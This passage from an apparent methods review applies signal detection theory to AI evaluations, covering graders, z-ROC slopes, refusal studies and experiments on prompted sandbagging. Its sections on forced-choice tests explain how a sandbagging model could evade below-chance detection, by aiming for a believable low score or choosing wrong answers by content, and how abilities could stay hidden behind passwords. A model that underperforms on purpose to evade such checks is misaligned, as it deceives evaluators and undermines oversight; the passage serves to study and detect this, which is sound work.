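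The fitted curve describes the answers only roughly. Models mostly responded to whether an action would make things worse, not to how much it would help or harm, and the median yes rate rose only from 43% at +1 to 46% at +3. In nine of the 21 models, the yes rate never reached one half, so the crossing point for those models is an extrapolation. Dong and colleagues therefore rely on the crossing point's sign and rank more than its exact value. They also found that the crossing point closely tracks c divided by d′, so it can move when d′ changes and c does not.

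A positive crossing point can also reflect a bias toward answering "no". To check for this, Dong and colleagues asked 16 models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. If the original crossing point is the model's threshold for acting plus its bias toward "no", the reversed one is the threshold minus that bias. The average of the two gives the threshold, and half their difference gives the bias. Four models had a strong bias toward "no" and thresholds near zero, while the other 12 remained reluctant to act after this adjustment.

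The team next tried to change readiness and ability separately. They altered a model's internal activity to make it say yes more often and then trained an unaltered copy to imitate it. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers. These are the results on questions held out from training:

| Model | Slope before | After imitation | After correct answers | Crossing point before | After imitation | After correct answers |
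|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

Imitation moved the crossing points without significantly changing the slopes, and it increased accuracy by one to five percentage points. Training on correct answers also raised the slopes, and it increased accuracy by 17 to 24 points. The slopes stayed stable after imitation partly because the team had chosen alterations that left slope and d′ nearly unchanged. Better evidence comes from five other benchmarks, where imitation left each model's AUC within 0.02 of its original value.

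Readiness has to be measured on the dangerous-capability test itself, because the study gives little support for measuring it on harmless questions and using the result to correct the test score. The slope predicted d′ on three of four other benchmarks about when to act, with correlations of about 0.7. However, the crossing point had almost no correlation with c on two of the four benchmarks and no reliable correlation on the other two.

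### Forced choice and scores below chance

A forced-choice test removes the option of refusing. The model must pick one of m options, only one of which is right. If the right answers are in random positions, a model with no knowledge scores 1/m on average. A model with some knowledge picks the right option whenever its evidence for that option exceeds its evidence for all the others. Under the equal-variance model, with no preference for any position, this gives:

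expected score = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With two options, the formula reduces to Φ(d′/√2), which is also the AUC. A d′ of 1 gives an expected score of 76% with two options but only 34% with ten, so raw scores from tests with different numbers of options aren't comparable.

Even in a forced-choice test, a model may favor options in a particular position. If the right answer is option C on 40% of the questions, a model that always picks C scores 40% without any knowledge. Rotating the options so that the right answer appears equally often in each position reduces that model's score to chance.

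Clinicians use forced-choice tests to detect patients who feign memory loss. A patient who remembers nothing should score about 50% on a test with two options. One who scores significantly lower must be using some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. The same test could in principle expose a sandbagging model, but only if the model avoids right answers very often. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers, deliberately misses a share s of those, and guesses the rest:

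score = k(1 − s) + (1 − k)/m

This is below 1/m only if s is greater than 1 − 1/m, whatever the value of k. To score below chance, the model must miss more than half of the questions it knows on a two-option test, and more than 90% of them on a ten-option test. A model that aims for a low but believable score, such as 30% on a ten-option test, will never fall below chance.

A score below chance shows that the answers carry information about which option is right, but it doesn't prove intent, because plausible wrong options can mislead a model that isn't trying to fail. GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings ranked human messages above AI ones, the reverse of the correct order, though nobody had told it to underperform. Laubrock points out that a bias towards one answer can't cause such a reversal, because it shifts the criterion for all texts alike.

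### Small models told to underperform

Three experiments from 2026 tested this idea on MMLU-Pro, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions with ten options, which cover general knowledge rather than dangerous capabilities. In the first, *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) told three small models to underperform deliberately on 500 questions in each of four subjects. The lowest score in any subject was 15.6%, above the 10% expected by chance.

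The instruction to underperform had little effect on Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which gave the same answers as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B did score lower, but mainly because it tended to choose options in the middle of the list. It chose E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. On physics questions whose right answer was E, the instruction raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points.

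When Cacioli instead told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy in economics was 2.4%, compared with 54.6% under normal instructions, and Phi's was 3.0%, compared with 52.2%. Both models could therefore avoid right answers but did not do so when told only to underperform. Llama's accuracy stayed above 10% in every subject even with this instruction.

In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) rotated the options on 2,000 questions to check whether the wrong options at E and F were more attractive than the others. Llama-3-8B chose E on 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% after rotation, although the content at E had changed every time. After rotation, it was right on 72.1% of the questions whose answer was at E and 4.3% of those whose answer was at A.

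Cacioli's planned main test gave a less clear result. Llama chose the same letter before and after rotation on 37.3% of the questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof that it was following position. It chose the same content on 19.7%. Its overall preference for certain positions was stable, but content still influenced which letter it chose for each question.

For Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, the question was whether more precise instructions would produce real avoidance. Llama-3-8B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B answered the same 2,000 questions under six instructions and a normal one:

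| Instruction | Llama-3-8B: correct | Llama-3-8B: answers at its favourite position | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: answers at its favourite position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 38.4% | 14.4% | 40.8% | 15.1% |
| Vague instruction to do badly | 29.9% | 23.2% | 32.6% | 25.0% |
| Underperform deliberately | 21.7% | 49.6% | 22.3% | 64.3% |
| Imitate a weaker model | 14.2% | 53.3% | 18.5% | 72.1% |
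| Give a wrong answer | 13.5% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 28.7% |
| Find the right answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | 99.9% | 12.8% | 87.4% |
| Pick the least likely answer | 16.9% | 35.5% | 18.4% | 57.4% |

The instruction that described avoidance most precisely produced the least avoidance. Both models chose position I for nearly all their answers, as they did when shown only the answer format and no question. Llama-3-8B scored 9.9%, which is chance level, because a model that always picks one letter is right only when the correct answer is at that letter.

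When given ordinary instructions to underperform, the models favoured one answer position but still did better on easier questions. Their answers therefore still contained some information about ability, which an evaluator would lose by discarding every test that showed a strong position preference.

Across the three experiments, a test for below-chance accuracy would have caught the underperformance only when models were told to pick the least likely answer, so passing such a test is not evidence that a model tried its best. Comparing how often a model picks each answer position under normal and suspect conditions would have flagged Llama immediately. But Cacioli doesn't know how often other high-pressure prompts would raise a false alarm. The models also had at most about 9 billion parameters and followed explicit instructions. A more capable model that chose its wrong answers by content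 would not leave a pattern in the positions it picked.

### Abilities that no condition brings out

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test that changes a model's apparent reason to underperform while keeping the questions the same. The model first answers harmless questions as they are. The questions it answered correctly are then repeated with a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. A fall in accuracy could mean sandbagging, but some fall is likely anyway because some of the first correct answers were lucky. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each question right on each attempt would score about 80% on the selected questions without sandbagging. Repeating those questions without the note would show how large this effect is.

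A model that hides its ability in both conditions would show no difference between them, and the questions it deliberately missed in the first round would never reach the second. Calculating d′ and c does not solve this problem. If a model answers at random in every condition, its d′ is zero whether it lacks the ability or conceals it. Evaluators would also miss an ability that a model was trained to reveal only after a password they don't have, or one that requires more reasoning than the test allows. The highest d′ they observe measures what the model can do under the conditions they tried, and its full ability may be greater.

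Laubrock found such a gap without any sandbagging. The models judged whether statements, some containing a negation, were true. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity identified the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect this information. Post-training then corrected their answers. An evaluator who had seen only the base models' answers would have recorded a low d′ and could not have known that further training would raise it.

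## The equal-variance assumption: how to test it and what changes when it fails

The formulas for d′ and c assume that scores for positive and negative cases are normally distributed with the same spread. In real data, the spreads often differ. For example, competent protocols may range from barely adequate to excellent, while incompetent ones all score about equally badly. Wixted notes that ROC curves from real data often depart from the shape that equal spreads imply. An analyst who uses d′ when the spreads differ can mistake a change in the pass mark for a change in discriminability, and can badly misjudge how a test will perform at an untried pass mark.

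### The z-ROC line

The unequal-variance model keeps the two normal distributions but lets their spreads differ. Negative cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Positive cases have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. If the cut is at k, then z(F) = −k, as in the equal-variance model. The cut lies (k − μ)/σ standard deviations above the mean of the positive cases, so z(H) = (μ − k)/σ. Replacing −k with z(F) gives:

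z(H) = μ/σ + z(F)/σ

A plot of z(H) against z(F), the z-ROC, is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1/σ. When the spreads are equal, the slope is 1 and the gap z(H) − z(F) is the same at every pass mark. A slope below 1 means positive cases vary more than negative ones, and a slope above 1 means they vary less.

The invented five-point grader, which scored 100 competent and 100 incompetent answers, has a slope well below 1. The table's last column gives d_a, an index that allows for unequal spreads.

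| Pass mark | z(F) | z(H) | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.05 | 0.00 | 2.05 | 1.58 |
| 4 | −0.99 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.57 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.59 |

z(H) rises by 1.34 and z(F) by 2.05 between the strictest and the most lenient of these pass marks, so the slope is about 0.65. That corresponds to a σ of about 1.5 and a μ of about 2. The four rows describe one grader at four pass marks, but someone who saw only the d′ column might think they described four graders of different quality.

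The drop in d′ has a simple formula. Substituting the definitions of d′ and c into the equation of the line, and writing s for its slope, gives:

change in d′ = change in c × 2(1 − s)/(1 + s)

With a slope of 0.65, making the criterion one unit stricter raises d′ by about 0.42. With a slope above 1, a stricter criterion lowers d′.

### An index for unequal spreads

To calculate d_a, an analyst divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

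d_a = μ / √[(1 + σ²)/2]

It equals d′ when σ is 1. For a μ of 2 and a σ of 1.5, it is 2/1.27, or about 1.57. An analyst who knows the slope can also calculate it from one pair of rates:

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

This formula produced the d_a column, which barely changes from row to row. The formula is easy to get wrong because texts define the ratio of the spreads in opposite directions. In his study of temperature, Cacioli defines s as the negative spread divided by the positive spread, but his printed formula multiplies z(H), rather than z(F), by s, which is correct only for the inverse ratio. With a slope of 0.65, his version would give the five-point grader a d_a of 2.4 at the strictest pass mark and 1.0 at the most lenient.

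The index is also directly related to the area under the curve. If we draw one positive and one negative case at random, the difference between their scores has a mean of μ and a variance of 1 + σ². The chance that the positive case scores higher is therefore:

AUC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)) = Φ(d_a/√2)

For a μ of 2 and a σ of 1.5, the area under the ROC curve is 0.87. The trapezoidal method, which slightly underestimates the area, gave 0.86 for the five-point grader.

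Other indices divide by a different average of the two standard deviations. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) compares them with the best discrimination any decision rule could achieve, and finds that dividing by the plain average often comes closer to that maximum than d_a does. In the example, the plain average gives 1.60 and the maximum is about 1.65. The choice of index makes little difference here, but a paper should state which one it uses, because the indices differ more as the standard deviations become more unequal.

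### Extrapolating from one pass mark

A larger problem arises when a tester measures one pair of rates and uses the equal-variance model to predict another. Suppose the true values are a μ of 2 and a σ of 1.5, and the tester measures the grader at a false-alarm rate of 0.16. The hit rate there is 75%, which gives a d′ of about 1.67. These are the equal-variance predictions for stricter and more lenient pass marks, next to the true rates:

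| Requirement | Quantity predicted | Equal-variance prediction | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 1% | Hit rate | 25% | 41% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | Hit rate | 8% | 23% |
| Hit rate of 95% | False-alarm rate | 49% | 68% |
| Hit rate of 99% | False-alarm rate | 75% | 93% |

When positive cases vary more than negative ones, the equal-variance model underestimates a grader's performance at strict pass marks and overestimates it at lenient ones. A tester who needed very few false alarms might therefore discard a usable grader. One who needed to catch 99% of competent answers would expect to send three quarters of the incompetent ones for expert review, but would end up sending nearly all of them. If the negative cases varied more, both errors would reverse.

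The relative gap between the true hit rate and the equal-variance prediction widens as the permitted false-alarm rate falls. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026), a study of how AI systems find relevant items among many stored memories, derives how fast the hit rate falls in the same two-normal model. At very low false-alarm rates, the hit rate is roughly proportional to the false-alarm rate raised to a power that approaches 1/σ². This limit is 1 for equal spreads and 0.44 for a σ of 1.5, though the curves approach it slowly. In the example, lowering the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% cuts the true hit rate from 23% to 13%, while the equal-variance model predicts a fall from 8% to 2%.

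One pair of rates is not enough to detect any of this, because a z-ROC line of any slope can pass through a single point. A hit rate of 75% with a false-alarm rate of 16% fits a slope of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 equally well. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, those three lines give hit rates of 35%, 8% and 0.7%. Wixted points out that any performance measure based on a single pair of rates implies a theory, even if it is advertised as theory-free. Two pairs determine a slope, but checking that the line is straight requires at least three.

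### Comparing the two models on rating data

With a rating scale, an analyst can fit both the equal-variance and unequal-variance models to the full table of scores and see which makes the observed counts more probable. Each model predicts the shares of positive and negative cases that fall in each score category. A program fits each model by maximum-likelihood estimation, adjusting the cuts, the distance between the means and, for the unequal-variance model, σ, to maximize the logarithm of the probability of the data.

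A five-point scale has four cuts, so the equal-variance model has five adjustable numbers and the unequal-variance model has six. The extra number always improves the fit a little. To test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce, the analyst doubles the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

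For the five-point grader, the result is about 4.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. The equal-variance model predicts that about five incompetent answers would get the top score and about six competent answers the lowest, but the actual counts were two and nine. This is modest evidence against equal spreads, and two common criteria for choosing between models give different answers. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalizes the extra parameter by 2 points and favors unequal spreads. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes it by the logarithm of the number of answers, here 5.3, and narrowly favors equal spreads.

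Many studies instead draw an ordinary regression line through the z-ROC points, which is easier but less reliable. Ordinary regression assumes that only the vertical coordinate contains error, but both rates have sampling error, and error in the horizontal coordinate tends to flatten the line. It also assumes that every point is equally precise, but points from rates near 0 or 1 are much less certain than points in the middle. Finally, it assumes that the errors are independent, but they are related because an answer that scores 5 counts as a pass at every pass mark. For the five-point grader, the regression slope is 0.65, but it would have been 0.57 with one incompetent answer at the top score and 0.71 with three.

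A better fit does not prove that unequal spreads are the cause. *Categorical Judgment with a Variable Decision Rule* (2016) calls fitting ROC curves a relatively weak test. It compares the equal-variance and unequal-variance models with a third, in which the cuts vary from trial to trial, using people's judgments of intensity and speech. Before the comparison, it excluded three intensity data sets that violated a basic assumption of detection models. In the remaining one, both alternatives scored better than the equal-variance model on a version of AIC for small samples. In the four speech data sets, the unequal-variance model scored best once and the variable-cut model three times.

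An automated grader's cuts could vary if it applied the same rubric more strictly to some answers than to others. If every cut varied by the same amount, d′ would be lower at every cut and the slope would stay at 1. But if the two distributions had equal spreads and a true d′ of 2.05, and the top cut stayed fixed while the lowest varied with a standard deviation of about 1.2, the measured d′ would fall from 2.05 at the top cut to 1.34 at the lowest, as it does for the five-point grader. The correction d_a would describe that grader's curve well, but it would be wrong to conclude that its competent answers varied more. Grading the same answers several times could help separate the explanations, since random variation in the cuts would change some scores between runs.

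### Levene's test on raw scores

When a grader produces numerical scores, Levene's test can compare their spreads directly. It takes the absolute distance of each score from its group's mean or median and tests whether the average distance differs between groups. It is less sensitive to non-normal data than the older test that compares the two variances.

Levene's test gives no significant evidence of unequal variances in the five-point grader's scores. The average distance from the group's center is 1.00 point for competent answers and 0.99 for incompetent ones, with a p-value of about 0.9. Yet for the same table, the z-ROC slope is 0.65 and the likelihood comparison gives some evidence against equal spreads. The results differ because Levene's test measures spread in points, while the z-ROC slope compares spreads on an underlying scale where both distributions are normal and a point need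 not have the same width everywhere. The five-point scale also has a maximum, so all 50 competent answers with the highest score count as equal, even if some are much better than others.

Raw scores can also have unequal variances when the equal-variance model holds. If the grader awarded 1, 2, 10, 50 and 1,000 points instead of 1 to 5, the ROC curve would not change, but competent answers would have a far larger spread in points. Levene's test is therefore informative about the equal-variance model only if the raw score is roughly normal in both groups. Neither a significant nor a non-significant result shows whether d′ is right.

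### Power, and how to support equality

A non-significant result from either kind of test may only mean that the sample was too small. If the five-point grader's true σ is 1.5, a likelihood comparison with 100 answers of each kind would detect the difference about 60% of the time, and it would need about 160 of each to reach 80%. If σ is 1.25 (a slope of 0.8), it would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time with 100 of each and would need more than 500 of each to reach 80%. Many checks of automated grading use fewer answers than that. These figures assume a scale with similar cuts and independent answers, so a set with several answers to each question would need more.

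Collapsing continuous scores into five categories makes the estimate of the spread nearly twice as uncertain. If the evidence were normally distributed and the grader reported it directly, 100 cases of each kind would be enough to detect a σ of 1.5 more than 95% of the time.

To support a claim that the spreads are about equal, an analyst needs an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The analyst first decides how large a difference would be harmless, then concludes that the spreads are equivalent only if the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval for the slope must lie entirely within the range chosen as harmless.

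The formula for the change in d′ can help to set the range of acceptable slopes. With a slope of 0.8, moving the criterion by half a unit changes d′ by 0.11, which may be tolerable when two graders' d′ values differ by 0.5. A tester could then accept slopes from 0.8 to 1.25, which allow errors of the same size in both directions. Extrapolating to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would require a much narrower range.

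With 100 answers of each kind on the five-point scale, the 90% interval for the slope would be wider than the range from 0.8 to 1.25, so the test could not establish equivalence even if the estimated slope were exactly 1. A tester would need roughly 600 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the spreads are equal. A tester with fewer answers can avoid the assumption by reporting the AUC or d_a, together with the hit and false-alarm rates at the pass mark in use.

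### Language models' confidence in their own answers

Two studies from 2026 measured z-ROC slopes for language models answering ordinary factual questions, not for tests of dangerous capabilities. The observer is the tested model rather than a grader. Correct answers count as positive and incorrect ones as negative. The evidence is the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens (pieces of words) in its own answer, which measures its confidence in what it wrote.

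In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli tested two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the base version of Llama-3-8B. Each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures. In all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, the regression slope was below 1 and unequal variances fit the data better by both AIC and BIC. Cacioli suggests that correct answers vary more because the models know some facts well and others only barely, while incorrect answers cluster at middling confidence. He compares the slopes to those in human recognition memory, which are typically about 0.8.

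The direction of the difference is less certain than those 42 results suggest. Cacioli also estimated the ratio of the spreads by maximum likelihood, which should match the regression slope. For the base model, the ratio was 1.17 and the slope was 0.78, so one method implies that incorrect answers vary more and the other implies that correct answers do. He attributes such gaps to departures from normality.

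The way he grouped the confidence values probably contributed as well. Cacioli divided their range into 20 bins of equal width, which left some bins nearly empty, especially for Mistral at low temperatures. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reanalysed the earlier trials with eight bins that each held an equal share of the answers at a temperature of 1, and added a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. He also corrected many of the reference labels. These are the estimates for one question set, TriviaQA, at a temperature of 1:

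| Model | Slope, equal-width bins | Maximum-likelihood ratio | Slope, equal-share bins | Slope, equal-share bins and corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | – | – | 0.99 | 1.01 |

For both Llama models, the slopes with equal-share bins nearly match the earlier maximum-likelihood ratios, while the equal-width regression slopes differ from both. The later figures suggest that the spreads are nearly equal in Gemma and that incorrect answers vary more in the base Llama model, so they no longer support the claim that correct answers vary more in every model. On a second question set, the four slopes were all higher but in the same order. Cacioli reports that the bootstrap intervals for three models exclude 1, but that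 passage still uses the slopes from the uncorrected labels.

The labels needed correcting because the program that marked the answers often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. A human check of 1,200 answers for the temperature study found that the program had missed 30.1% of the correct ones. Cacioli argued in that study that these errors affected all conditions alike and left comparisons intact. The later study found that the program missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 percentage points and its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.79. A further check found that 18.4% of the answers the new program still rejected were correct.

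Label errors in one direction can make equal spreads look unequal. Suppose a grader has equal spreads and a d′ of 2, half the answers are competent, and experts wrongly fail a random 20% of the competent ones. The answers labelled incompetent then include some competent ones, which widens the spread of their scores. At moderate pass marks, the z-ROC slope rises from 1 to about 1.4. If the experts instead wrongly passed 20% of the incompetent answers, the slope would fall to about 0.7.

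A close linear fit doesn't rule this out. In the example with wrongly failed answers, a regression line through three z-ROC points has an R² above 0.99, although the mixture isn't a normal distribution. R² is the share of vertical variation the line accounts for, and it is almost always high on a z-ROC because both coordinates can only rise as the pass mark falls. The R² values of at least 0.98 in Cacioli's later study are therefore weak evidence that the confidence values are normally distributed.

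### What temperature changed

The temperature study also included an equivalence test. Before collecting data, Cacioli predicted that temperature would move the criterion and leave the AUC unchanged. He used simulations to set 0.016 as the largest change in AUC that he would still treat as no change. The AUC rose by between 0.071 and 0.146 from the lowest temperature to the highest, so the prediction failed. It rose because the confidence values of correct and incorrect answers overlapped less. Accuracy fell, so the rise did not mean that the models knew more.

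Some of that rise may also come from the equal-width bins. Answers in the same bin count as ties, so crowded bins lower the measured AUC. At the lowest temperature, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a d_a of 1.43, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.84, but its measured AUC was only 0.74. At the highest temperature, its measured AUC was 0.81, but its d_a had barely changed (1.50, with overlapping confidence intervals). Cacioli reports that the AUC was robust to the choice of bins, but Mistral's AUC at a temperature of 1 was 0.71 in this study and 0.86 in the reanalysis with equal-share bins and uncorrected labels.

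In the later study, Cacioli measured how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is correct. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, this hardly changed for the three instruction-trained models but rose clearly for the base Llama model. Its d_a also rose most convincingly in the temperature study, from 1.03 to 1.57. An effect of temperature on discriminability is therefore well supported for one of the four models.

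### Moving the criterion on purpose

Laubrock tested more directly whether d′ stays constant when a model's bias shifts. The task was recognising AI-written text, so this was again not a dangerous-capability evaluation. The prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Testing six base models and their post-trained versions on three collections of texts, with two orders for the answer options, gave 72 comparisons.

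Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14, in no consistent direction. The 95% interval for the change in d′ excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about four. But in many conditions the model gave the same answer to nearly every text, so c could hardly move. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, c moved reliably every time and d′ in three, with an average change in d′ of 0.10. Two other changes to the prompt had similar effects:

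| Change to the prompt | Average change in c | Average change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts raised from 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Order of the answer options reversed | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Sentence about the share of AI texts added | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Laubrock concludes that the assumption of a constant d′ held approximately. The averages ignore the sign of each change, so sampling error alone would put them above zero. But the 11 intervals that include zero don't establish that d′ was constant in those comparisons. That would take an equivalence test, such as requiring each 90% interval to lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

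The result is not evidence for equal spreads either, because Laubrock calculated d′ as √2·z(AUC) from the models' graded preferences. Under the unequal-variance model, that formula gives d_a. Moving the criterion along fixed distributions doesn't change the AUC, whatever their spreads. If he had calculated d′ from single pairs of hit and false-alarm rates, and the z-ROC slope had been 0.65, a shift of 1.19 in c would have changed d′ by about 0.5 with no change in discriminability.

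For the same reason, unequal spreads can't explain the changes in d′ that Laubrock did find. Where those changes are real, the prompt must have altered how the model ranked the texts. In the base models, the stated share moved preferences by nearly the same amount for every text, so it acted almost like a pure shift of the cut. In most post-trained models, the amount varied much more from text to text, which can change the ranking.

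### Could unequal spreads explain the system-prompt results?

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, the study of refusals, used the equal-variance formula, so its estimates of d′ could change just because a prompt moved the criterion. Prompts that put answering first had a higher mean d′ than those that put evidence or clarification first. They also had the highest mean c, which is the pattern a slope below 1 would produce.

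The known range of c limits how much this can explain. Mean c was lowest with the refusing prompts, about 0.25 below its value with the answering prompts, so no other group of prompts can differ from the answering prompts by more than that. If every model had the same slope, these are the largest changes in mean d′ that such a difference in c could cause by itself:

| z-ROC slope | Largest apparent change in d′ |
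|---|---|
| 0.52 | +0.16 |
| 0.65 | +0.11 |
| 0.78 | +0.06 |
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.18 | −0.04 |

The observed difference between the answering and evidence prompts was 0.21. The slope would have to be about 0.41 or lower to produce all of it, which is below every slope in Cacioli's two studies. Those slopes come from a different task, so they are only a rough guide to plausible slopes for refusals. The limit also applies to averages over models with similar slopes, so a few models with very low slopes and large shifts in c could contribute more.

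Unequal spreads are thus a plausible cause of part of the difference, but probably not all of it. A smaller experiment in Cacioli's temperature study also suggests that prompts can change discriminability. A system prompt asking for caution lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25 while changing c by at most 0.11. Unequal spreads can't easily explain that drop because d_a already allows for them, although the estimates come from the same equal-width bins.

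The effect of clarity does not fit a slope below 1. Clearer prompts lowered mean c by 0.15, which would make d′ appear to fall by about 0.06 if the slope were 0.65, but mean d′ rose slightly. The rise was not significant, and a slightly larger real improvement could have outweighed the apparent fall.

Unequal spreads might better explain why the differences in d′ had no consistent direction across models. All 13 models had a higher c with the answering prompts than with the refusing prompts. If the slope were below 1 in some models and above 1 in others, as Cacioli's later estimates suggest for confidence, this increase in c would raise d′ in the first group and lower it in the second, even if no model's discriminability changed.

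The unsafe requests came from HarmBench and XSTest, while all the safe ones came from XSTest. Mixing blatant requests with more ambiguous ones would tend to give the unsafe class a wider spread, which is a reason to expect a slope below 1 in at least some models.

Gupta and Tanwisuth could check this with the data they have. Each model has a pair of rates for each of 24 combinations of priority and clarity, and the ROC curves they fitted assume a slope of 1. Letting the slope vary would show whether a line with a different slope fits a model's points better. If the points still scattered around that line by more than sampling error, the prompts would have changed discriminability as well. The analysis would have to account for the same requests appearing under every prompt, and the slope estimate would be imprecise for any model whose criterion moved only a little. Asking each model to rate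 how unsafe a request is, as well as to answer or refuse it, would give points over a wider range.

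## The normality assumption: how to test it and what to use instead

The equal-variance and unequal-variance models both assume two normal distributions on a hidden scale of evidence. Automated graders rarely produce scores that look normal, but that alone is no reason to reject either model. The models require only that a single increasing transformation of the scores would make both distributions normal. Statisticians call such a pair of distributions binormal.

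Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, imagine the two distributions drawn on a sheet of rubber. Stretching the sheet sideways unevenly changes their shapes but not the share of each that lies above the cut, so the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the ROC curve stay the same. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, therefore treats normality as an assumption about the ROC curve, which testers can observe, rather than about the underlying distributions. If the assumption holds, the z-ROC is a straight line.

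### Raw scores and the hidden scale

*The Use of the 'Binormal' Model for Parametric ROC Analysis* (Hanley, 1996) gives an example in which the raw scores are far from normally distributed. Negative and positive scores both follow exponential distributions, which are highest at zero and fall steadily, with means of 1 and 4 respectively. The AUC is 0.8, and the ROC curve is H = F^0.25.

A Shapiro-Wilk test checks whether the sorted values in a sample are spaced as normal values would be. It would reject normality for almost any sample of 50 scores from either of these distributions. Yet a straight z-ROC line through the points at false-alarm rates of 1% and 50% comes within 1.2 percentage points of the true hit rate at every false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 90%, so a tester who abandoned the normal model because of the Shapiro-Wilk result would gain almost no accuracy in estimating hit rates.

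Hanley also chose pairs of curves that differed as much as possible while having the same AUC, whether or not they were normal. He rescaled each pair to make the negative distribution exactly normal, and the positive one then looked close to normal too. But he judged this by eye, and his distributions were all smooth. None had a separate lump of low-scoring positives, which is a common problem in capability tests.

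The shape of the raw scores does matter if an analyst calculates d′ from means and standard deviations:

d′ = (mean of positives − mean of negatives) / √[(s₁² + s₀²)/2]

Here s₁ and s₀ are the two standard deviations. If a grader's hidden evidence has equal spreads and a d′ of 2, but its reported score is the exponential of that evidence, the formula gives 0.92. Taking logarithms of the scores first gives the correct value of 2. For the five-point grader, the formula gives 1.62 when the levels are scored 1 to 5 and 1.35 when they are scored 1, 2, 10, 50 and 1,000.

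Whether the raw scores are normal also matters if a tester sets a pass mark from the negatives' mean and standard deviation. A pass mark 2.33 standard deviations above the mean gives a false-alarm rate of 1% for normal scores but 3.6% for Hanley's exponential negatives.

### Why automated scores look abnormal

Some departures from normality affect only the raw scores. HarmBench's reference scores have only four possible values, so they can't be normal, and a large enough sample will always fail a Shapiro-Wilk test. The models for rating data allow for this because each score covers a range of the hidden scale. They also allow for many answers getting the highest or lowest score. The five-point grader gives its top score to half the competent answers and its lowest score to half the incompetent ones, and the fitted model treats everything beyond the last cut at each end as one category.

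A pass/fail task gives only one pair of rates, which is too little to test normality. Evaluators can get more score levels, and so more pairs, by awarding credit for intermediate steps or by running each task ten times and counting the successes. These counts follow a binomial distribution if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Hanley (1988) defends the normal form as a robust choice in *The Robustness of the "Binormal" Assumptions Used in Fitting ROC Curves*, and the binomial is one of the alternative models he considers.

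Mixtures are a more serious problem because there may be no rescaling that makes them normal. Suppose a positive case is a run on a task the tested model can do. In some of those runs, the model may refuse or hit a token limit before finishing. These runs can score as low as those of a model that lacks the ability, so the positive class contains two groups with very different scores.

Negative cases can also come from more than one distribution. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli calculated the probability that each model assigned to the correct answers supplied by the test. The d_a between these and random wrong answers was 1.7 to 3.4, but it was about zero between these and the model's own wrong answers, because a model generates text to which it assigns high probability. The negative scores in a test set containing both kinds of wrong answer could therefore have two peaks.

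### A worked mixture

Suppose negative scores are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In 80% of the positive runs, the model makes a real attempt, and those scores are normal with a mean of 2.5 and the same standard deviation. The other 20% are refusals and unfinished runs, whose scores have the same distribution as the negatives. If the cut is at k, the hit rate is:

H = 0.8Φ(2.5 − k) + 0.2F

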